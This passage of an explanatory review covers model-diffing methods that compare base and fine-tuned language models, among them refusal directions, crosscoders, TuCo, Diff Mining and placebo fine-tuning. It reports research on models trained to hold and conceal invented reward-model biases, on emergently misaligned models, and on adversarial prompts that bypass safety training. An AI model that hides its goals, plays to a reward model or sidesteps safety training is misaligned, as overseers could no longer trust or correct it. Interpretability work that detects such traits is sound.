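The base model's direction had little effect on the Instruct model. Fine-tuning may have changed what controls refusal, or the procedure may not have found a good direction in the base model, which refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with. Erasing the direction lowered this only to 17%. Still, adding the same direction to the Tulu model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, so it was not meaningless. These results alone don't settle whether fine-tuning created the ability to refuse or brought out an existing one.

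Different developers fine-tuned the Tulu and Instruct models separately from the same base model, yet the Tulu model's direction worked well in the Instruct model, especially when added. The developers may have used similar examples of refusals, or the shared base model may have led both kinds of fine-tuning to a similar direction. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat both kinds of fine-tuning on a different base model.

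Every comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned versions has the same limitation, because the models all share the same pre-training, as in a single row of the two-by-two design. The table lists what each kind of result supports.

| Result | Supported claim about origin | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or trace succeeds on one finished model | None about the stage of training | When and from what data the model learned the behaviour |
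| A probe calibrated on known histories flags a fact as recent | The fact is more likely to have come late in training, if the reference cases are similar | How much more likely, without an estimate of how common late facts are |
| Traces for facts match in the base and fine-tuned models | The strongest sites were in place before fine-tuning | Which pre-training text produced them, and where fine-tuning puts new facts |
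| The base model's truthfulness direction works after fine-tuning | Training up to the base checkpoint was enough to produce a usable direction | Whether fine-tuning could have produced one without it |
| The base model's refusal direction mostly fails after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning probably changed what controls refusal | Which examples did so, and how much they relied on pre-training |

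## What does comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model reveal?

Du and colleagues decided in advance to compare facts, truthfulness and refusal in base and fine-tuned models. Model diffing can also search the activations or outputs of both models for whatever has changed, without choosing topics first. Any difference between the two models must have arisen after the base checkpoint. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning created something new or altered something already present from pre-training, and which part of the fine-tuning caused the difference.

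### One dictionary for two models

In 2024, Lindsey and others introduced the crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Where a sparse autoencoder learns a set of features, or dictionary, for one model, a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two. It reads both models' activations on the same text, calculates one strength f for each feature, and uses those strengths to rebuild both sets of activations:

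base activations ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁(base) + f₂ × d₂(base) + …

fine-tuned activations ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁(tuned) + f₂ × d₂(tuned) + …

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, d(base) and d(tuned). If a feature is no help in rebuilding the base model's activations, training should shrink its base direction to nothing. Researchers use the lengths (norms) of the two directions to classify the feature:

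norm ratio = ½ × [1 + (‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / the larger norm]

A ratio of 1 means only the fine-tuned model seems to use the feature, 0 means only the base model seems to, and 0.5 means the two models' directions for the feature are equally long.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They classified each feature by a ratio comparing its decoder norms in the two models, calling it chat-only if the ratio was above 0.9 and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. The original training method produced 3,176 features that met the chat-only threshold, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

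### How a penalty makes shared features look new

The original method discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once by adding an L1 penalty to the loss. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖)

This can mislabel a shared feature in two ways. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, f is fixed at 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. For each model, the crosscoder chooses the length b that minimises

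(true strength − b)² + 0.6 × b

The best length is the true strength minus 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.7 and the base direction a length of 0. The norm ratio is then 1, which labels the concept chat-only even though the base model contains it at almost a third of the chat model's strength.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns two copies of the same concept, each of which looks exclusive to one model. This can happen because the penalty doesn't favor a shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with a length of 1 in both models adds 2f to the penalty, and so do two separate features, one for each model and each with a length of 1, if they are active on the same text. Minder and colleagues found base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

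To detect these errors, they developed latent scaling. They take a feature's chat direction and find the multiple β of it that best fits some target y in each model, by minimising

sum over texts of ‖β × f × d(tuned) − y‖²

In the shrinkage test, y is what the crosscoder failed to rebuild, while in the decoupling test it is what the crosscoder did rebuild, possibly with other features. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature that is specific to the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, the concept's real relative strength. A feature counted as chat-specific only if its ratio was below 0.2 in the shrinkage test and below 0.5 in the decoupling test.

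They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the most active features in each batch, about 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction all the way to zero, and a concept split into two copies takes up two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed both tests. Its norm ratios also correlated with the latent scaling results, at 0.87 for shrinkage and 0.73 for decoupling, so the ratio was a reasonable guide for this crosscoder.

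### What the chat-only features do

Many features in the improved crosscoder were easy to interpret. One responded to requests for dangerous instructions, another to insulting generalisations about a nationality, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings.

To test whether such features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model. On early tokens of the answer, adding the half of the features with the highest norm ratios reduced this divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the features with the lowest ratios did slightly better than those with the highest.

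Using the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap on early tokens but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A list of crosscoder features therefore leaves out much of what fine-tuning changed. These percentages also aren't shares of fine-tuning's total effect, because the later layers already belonged to the chat model.

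About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The base model had probably seen few such markers in pre-training. A feature active on them could represent an idea learned in fine-tuning, or an idea learned in pre-training that now also appears on these markers.

The crosscoder can't tell these cases apart, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that false positives may persist even with BatchTopK. The direction for an existing concept can rotate during fine-tuning, which may make the concept look new. Each crosscoder feature has two directions, one for each model, so it can in principle represent a simple rotation. It has more trouble if the concept also becomes active on different text, because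 the feature has a single activation strength for both models.

### Dictionaries built around the difference

A crosscoder uses most of its dictionary to represent what the two models have in common. An alternative is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. In early tests on Gemma 2 2B, this captured more of the difference in behaviour than a crosscoder did. But subtraction discards the starting values, so a concept that grows from 2 to 5 leaves the same difference as a new one that grows from 0 to 3.

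Bricken and others (2024) tried to separate changes in the model from changes in the text. According to Barez and colleagues, their method starts with a dictionary trained on the base model and continues training it in stages: on the base model with fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with ordinary data, and on the fine-tuned model with fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last stage are the most likely to come from fine-tuning.

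Small changes are a particular problem for crosscoders. If fine-tuning affects a rare feature, ignoring it hardly increases the average error, so the dictionary spends its places on common features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and add a loss that only the remaining features can reduce:

‖(tuned activations − base activations) − sum over unshared features of f × [d(tuned) − d(base)]‖²

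Researchers also trained the Delta-Crosscoder on answers written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to see. They tested it on ten models deliberately given a known peculiarity, such as a false belief or emergent misalignment. It found a feature that influenced the peculiarity in all ten. A crosscoder that reserved places for shared features but lacked the new loss succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four.

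A method designed to find small differences might also find ones that don't exist. As a check, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy. They used a simpler norm ratio in which 0.5 again means equal lengths, and all the unshared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a useful minimum test, but it doesn't show how many irrelevant features the method would find after harmless fine-tuning, which also changes a model.

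When researchers added the misalignment direction to the model from before the harmful fine-tuning, that model misbehaved too. They concluded that this model already had the capability but that it was normally inactive. Their experiment on false beliefs makes this inference doubtful. One model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When the researchers added the corresponding direction to the model from before this training, it endorsed the claim, which it had previously rejected. The direction was learned partly from the fine-tuned model's activations, so it may carry information that the earlier model lacked. Successful steering shows that the earlier model's layers can respond to the direction, but not that the model already contained the behaviour.

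Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reserved parts of the dictionary for each model and found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no such feature, but DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a similar one. Anthropic cautions that the method does not determine where a feature came from. DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning a Qwen3 base model on text from its own R1 model, so the feature could have come from Qwen's pre-training or from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. An obvious next step is to test the shared base model for the same feature.

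### Splitting each layer's output

Instead of listing features, one could try to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this by splitting the output of every layer in the fine-tuned model. Each layer reads the current activations x and adds its output to them. They run the corresponding base layer on the same x and call whatever is left over the fine-tuning component:

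fine-tuned layer's output = base layer's output + fine-tuning component

The split is exact by definition. To calculate the Tuning Contribution (TuCo), they add up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compare the sizes of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖ / (‖sum of base outputs‖ + ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖)

TuCo lies between 0 and 1. A basic check compared web text with conversations of the kind used in fine-tuning. In eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web text at least 89% of the time. TuCo also tended to be lower when adversarial prompts succeeded in bypassing a model's safety training. This fits the idea that such prompts weaken the effect of fine-tuning, but the measurements alone don't show that the lower TuCo caused the failures.

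A TuCo of 0.1 does not mean that fine-tuning caused 10% of a response. Consider a model with two layers and a single activation. The second layer is identical in the base and fine-tuned versions, and it adds nine times the amount by which the activation exceeds 1.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting activation | 1 | 1 |
| First layer adds | 0 | 1 |
| Second layer adds | 0 | 9 |
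| Final activation | 1 | 11 |

The fine-tuning component is 1 in the first layer and 0 in the second, where the base and fine-tuned models are the same. The base outputs, calculated on the fine-tuned model's activations, are 0 and 9. TuCo is therefore 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. But without fine-tuning, the final activation would have been 1 instead of 11, a difference of 10.

TuCo goes wrong here because it runs the base layers on activations that fine-tuning has already altered. The 9 units come from an interaction in which a pre-trained layer amplifies a change made by fine-tuning, but TuCo attributes all 9 to pre-training. Its two parts can add up exactly to the total without matching the effects of changing pre-training or fine-tuning.

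Nuti and colleagues do prove a link between the size of the fine-tuning component and its effect. If the component is small enough relative to the base outputs at every layer, the final activations of the base and fine-tuned models must be close. The guarantee is loose, though, because it contains the factor

(1 + sensitivity of the base layers)^(number of layers)

If a layer's output can change by at most as much as its input, the sensitivity is 1, and for 32 layers the factor is about 4.3 billion. The theorem also uses the largest ratio at any layer, while TuCo uses only the final sums, in which contributions from different layers may cancel.

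TuCo measures internal changes, which the researchers see as an advantage over comparing final activations. In one test, they gave Llama 2 7B more and more examples of refusals before a harmless question. The difference between the two models' final activations at first shrank relative to the size of the activations, while TuCo grew. TuCo can therefore show internal changes that a comparison of outputs misses, but it can't replace measuring a counterfactual effect.

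### From a stronger effect to the training data

Nuti and colleagues also changed the strength of the fine-tuning component while the model ran:

new activations = x + base layer's output + α × fine-tuning component

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model. Raising it to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The paper takes this as a sign that Christian beliefs were strongly represented in the fine-tuning data.

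The experiment is good evidence that the change made by fine-tuning affects these answers, at least when someone amplifies it. The conclusion about the data doesn't follow, because fine-tuning might have taught the model to sound kind and conventional, and pre-training might have linked that manner with religious belief. Amplifying the change could then increase agreement with Christian beliefs even if the fine-tuning data never mentioned religion. Emergent misalignment also shows that fine-tuning can strengthen a trait that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning text.

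The 24% figure is also a selected example. Across 23 behaviours, choosing the best α for each raised agreement by an average of 1.6% to 5.2%, depending on the model. Meta hasn't released Llama 2's fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't check it for religious content. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could remove religious text from the fine-tuning data, retrain, and see whether agreement falls.

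### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The difference between two models sometimes reveals what the fine-tuning was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with a known peculiarity, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original version 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

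To interpret these averages, they inserted an average into a prompt that makes the model name a token, which produced a list of words. They also added it to the activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the answers turned into recipes. For most of the models, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

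To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents could only question the two models. A separate model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the topic.

| Agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
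| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base can reveal a trait without revealing the training text. One model acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, in which it was fine-tuned on sequences of numbers. Its activation differences pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty". An investigator could discover the preference from these words, but would be wrong to conclude that the fine-tuning data was about cats.

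Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the signal is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it fell in Qwen and Llama, so the constant signal had been making them worse at predicting such text. In Gemma it rose slightly, about as much as after control replacements.

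This explanation implies that more varied training data should weaken the signal, and it did. The researchers added web text of the kind used in pre-training to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the signal considerably. With equal amounts of each, on average none of the agents could identify the topic. Llama 3.2 1B lost almost all of the signal at the one-to-ten ratio, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned.

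Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The researchers also compared some finished models with the original base model, so the difference included both the chat training and the later narrow training. The agent still identified the narrow topic about as well. The most recent narrow training may therefore stand out most in a comparison, even if earlier stages did more to shape the model's behaviour.

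### Looking at tokens instead of activations

Adding web text does not necessarily remove the information; it may only hide it from one method. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For each token v after a given text, they calculate

difference(v) = fine-tuned logit(v) − base logit(v)

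One method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position in a set of texts, then counts how often each token is listed. The suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text produce 3 million entries. The most frequent tokens characterize the fine-tuning. For example, if a model has learned about cakes, the score for "cake" may rise slightly in thousands of unrelated sentences without the word ever becoming likely enough to appear in an answer.

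Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the earlier method, which uses activation differences, on models whose fine-tuning data contained up to twice as much web text as documents on the topic. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of web text to topic documents and helped the investigating agent more. The earlier method needs a strong average signal, whereas Diff Mining can use small changes in the probabilities of tokens that remain very unlikely. Diff Mining also doesn't need access to activations, but the two models must use the same tokens.

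They then applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which other researchers had trained to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. They could connect the top tokens with at least a third of the 52 biases. These tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appeared in another bias.

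The choice of text affected which changes the comparison revealed. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a bias about expressing probabilities as odds. A change that appears only in unusual contexts could remain hidden if nobody chooses the right text.

The figure of a third also depends on having the list of biases to compare with the tokens. The token "chocolate" is a helpful clue, but it doesn't show that the model adds chocolate to recipes because it believes a reward model would like it. Vaguer tokens such as "Tech" and "math" could match many hypotheses. A useful check would be to count how many matches the method finds with a list of biases the model was never taught.

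The comparison can also reveal the style of the fine-tuning documents. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, the researchers grouped tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. They traced these fragments to headings in the synthetic documents, which were unrelated to the facts the documents were meant to teach.

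### What narrow test models can show

Researchers like to test comparison methods on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what the fine-tuning was meant to do. But a method may succeed on these models only because the narrow data left a strong signal. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn against treating them as realistic examples of broader fine-tuning. They recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data while checking that the model still learns what it should.

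The warning applies to the Delta-Crosscoder because all ten of its successes were on narrowly fine-tuned models, several of them of kinds that activation differences can already identify. These results show that the method finds narrow changes better than other crosscoders do, but they are weaker evidence that it would find a rare, unwanted behaviour in a model trained on millions of varied conversations.

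Mixing in web text does not make a test model fully realistic. A model fine-tuned on one set of synthetic documents and some web pages has a much simpler training history than a real assistant, and the researchers can't rule out other artificial traces that their methods didn't detect.

### Placebos for fine-tuning

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so finding a change is not enough to explain a new behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the model they are studying with a placebo, which is another copy of the base model fine-tuned in the same way but without the ingredient they suspect. An explanation is specific to that ingredient only if it applies to the studied model and not to the placebo.

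They demonstrated this with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice and another, the placebo, on correct medical advice, with the same training settings. On 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms, the original model recommended immediate medical help 29% of the time. Training on the harmful advice lowered this rate by between 8.6 and 29 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). The placebo's rate did not change significantly. The harmful content of the advice therefore explains the drop, rather than fine-tuning on medical text in general.

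They then looked for the change inside the model and found that the activations of the original and harmful models differed most at the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activations at that layer into the harmful model raised the rate of urgent recommendations by 11.8 points, while copying activations at an early layer had no significant effect. Copying the harmful model's activations into the original lowered its rate by 18.3 points.

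The same layer replacement did not significantly raise the placebo's rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the placebo had not lost the behaviour, so there was nothing to restore. A harder test is whether the internal changes are specific to harmful training. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original and harmful models showed that features for confusion and acute injuries weakened, while one for diet and long-term health strengthened. Training on correct medical advice might have changed some of these features too. Measuring them in the placebo would show which changes both models share, so that those could be set aside.

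A similar control would improve the other methods. One could run a crosscoder on a chat model and on a placebo trained on equally long conversations without refusals, then see which supposed refusal features appear only in the chat model. For the claim about Christian beliefs, the placebo would be a model fine-tuned on the same data without the religious text. If amplifying this model's fine-tuning component raised agreement just as much, the religious text could not explain the increase.

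## Does fine-tuning create abilities or bring out ones already there?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model and a placebo can show that fine-tuning changed something. The change could be a new ability, or easier access to one the base model already had. Researchers have argued about this mostly in mathematics and programming, where fine-tuned models do far better than their base models and a program can check the answers. They disagree partly about what "already there" means.

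### Three tests of "already there"

In a sampling test, a researcher gives the base model the same problem many times and counts the problem as solved if any answer is right. In an elicitation test, she checks whether the ability appears when she leaves the weights alone but changes the prompt slightly, supplies the first words of the answer, or steers the activations. In an internal test, she looks for the mechanism, for example with a probe or by checking whether a direction from the base model still works after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues found that the direction for truthfulness still worked but the one for refusal mostly did not.

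The usual measure for a sampling test is pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. At 0.1%, pass@256 is 23%.

These tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times per problem would get at least one correct answer on 23% of the problems without any mathematical ability. A model can also fail a test despite representing related information. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pre-trained models on a corpus with medical text filtered out. The models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, yet a probe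 could distinguish medical words from others in their activations almost as well as in a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

A failed elicitation test is also hard to interpret. On some datasets, Sun and Dredze saw no progress before fine-tuning, even though the prompts contained four solved examples. Fine-tuning helped most on these datasets. It may have taught the models the tasks, or the models may have already partly learned something that the four examples failed to bring out.

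### A small change on top of an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. They pre-trained small models on artificial tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them only to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred one more time than a. A model that could count a's could therefore get every answer right by adding one to that count. The researchers call this kind of small addition a wrapper.

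Models that had rarely counted b's in pre-training learned this shortcut and failed on strings where the pattern didn't hold. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, it went back to counting a's and got worse at its new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. The evidence was clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pre-training rate. At a tenth, the probe recovered less in models that had learned the shortcut.

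When the models were then trained to count a's again, those that had practised counting both letters a good deal in pre-training recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 updates. Those that had hardly practised counting b's took about 3,000. A control model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate.

A similar experiment used models trained on simple English stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. The control's pre-training data contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most.

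| Updates of renewed training | Fine-tuned at the higher learning rate | Fine-tuned at the lower learning rate | No twists in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

All three models wrote equally few twists at the start, so their behaviour did not show that their training histories differed. A difference in behaviour appeared in the first few hundred updates and was gone by update 3,000.

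These experiments were somewhat biased towards finding wrappers, because the researchers chose tasks for which pre-training had supplied something useful. Even so, some of the models learned the new skill of counting b's properly during fine-tuning, when the shortcut worked for only some of the examples and the learning rate was high enough.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

The current dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. The model learns from differences between the scores of its answers to the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are wrong. This is some reason to expect that such training mainly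 strengthens what a model can already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the main case that fine-tuning brings out abilities already there. They compared base models with versions of the same models further trained only by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did much better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics tests. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva problem set than its trained version did.

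Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 100% and lowers the other to 0%. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems in GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. For the two problems they tested, these answers were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones. They concluded that the base model already contained the reasoning paths.

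That conclusion is less secure than the sampling results because it rests on perplexity, which averages over tokens and so can hide a crucial step that the model is very unlikely to produce. Suppose 999 tokens of a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 0.9, and the remaining token has a probability of one in a million. The answer's perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, but the answer is 900,000 times less likely.

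*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues against treating the fall in pass@256 as evidence that a model has learned nothing new. The researchers selected problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that, after training, the model lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve but gained 5.4% that it had not solved. Some turnover like this would happen by chance. A problem that the base model solves in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. To count real gains, researchers need to compare the trained model with a second batch of answers from the base model.

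### Two opening tokens

A short opening can sometimes improve a base model's answers as much as fine-tuning does. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. The researchers looked for an opening after which the model's repeated answers to the same problem tended to agree, and didn't use the correct answers to choose it.

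The probability of an answer is the product of two factors:

P(opening and continuation) = P(opening) × P(continuation, given the opening)

In these models, reinforcement learning mainly changed the first factor. In the paper's own training run, it raised the probability of the two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After those two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. Longer answers don't explain the improvement, because some other openings led to answers about twice as long, yet accuracy was lower than with no fixed opening.

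The researchers then traced the effect to training data. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". They trained two copies of a checkpoint from before mid-training on 10 billion tokens of this data, one with the data unchanged and the other with "okay" replaced by "chicken". When both models were made to begin with "Chicken" instead of "Okay", accuracy was 2.4% for the model trained on the unchanged data and 37.2% for the one trained on the edited data. The two runs had the same starting point, data order and random seed, so the edit explains the difference.

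"Okay" still worked when the researchers supplied it as the opening in the edited model, giving 38.3% accuracy, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. But its probability after the line breaks had fallen from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced it. In a further run, they also put "Okay" in front of questions in the training data. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

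These results support the view that reinforcement learning brings out an existing ability, but some of that ability may have come from the synthetic traces rather than from pre-training on web text. The models that generated those traces had probably gone through reinforcement learning, so part of the ability may have come from another model's fine-tuning.

An opening has less effect on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each.

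| What the researchers did | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens taken from the trained model | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

In the third row, the program used the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. Most of the replacements Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary wording changes, not the reflective words often associated with reasoning. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined types of positions lowered its accuracy to 4.5%.

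Borrowing 4% of the tokens is a substantial intervention. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each. The experiment shows that the important differences between the models are concentrated in relatively few places, but the base model could not have found those places or made those choices by itself. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), while the combination solved 67.5%. The researchers caution that a limited number of attempts can't identify every reasoning path a model could produce.

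### Steering a base model with another model's timing

A more elaborate elicitation test is to try to rebuild the trained model's ability from parts of the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) call this constructive model diffing in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Thinking models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result. For each kind, they trained a direction that makes the base model more likely to take such a step. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations selected a kind of step, and the program added the corresponding direction to the base model's activations. The researchers measured

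recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking model's accuracy − base accuracy)

The method worked far better for models trained by reinforcement learning than for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's answers. Average recovery over three mathematics tests was 76% for the four reinforcement-trained models. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but its results for the four distilled models average about 8%. Including QwQ, which had both kinds of training, brings the average to 11%.

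The cleanest comparison is between three thinking models built from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model, with similar final scores on MATH-500:

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
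| QwQ | Distillation-style training, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The models are less comparable at smaller sizes. With 1.5 billion weights, the distilled model scored 93% and the reinforcement-trained one 59%, but they came from different base models.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-trained models support part of this conclusion. Choosing the kind of step at random lowered recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast when they sampled repeatedly from models. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

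High recovery is stronger evidence here than low recovery. When recovery is high, the base model can produce most of the improvement without any change to its weights, although the thinking model is still guiding it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could mean either that distillation created new mechanisms or that a few fixed directions are a poor way to bring out existing ones.

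### Tasks the starting model never solved

To show that reinforcement learning can create an ability, researchers look for tasks on which the starting model always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all of them.

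Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no program passed every check, so there was nothing to reward. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each check a program passed. Learning started but soon stalled, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

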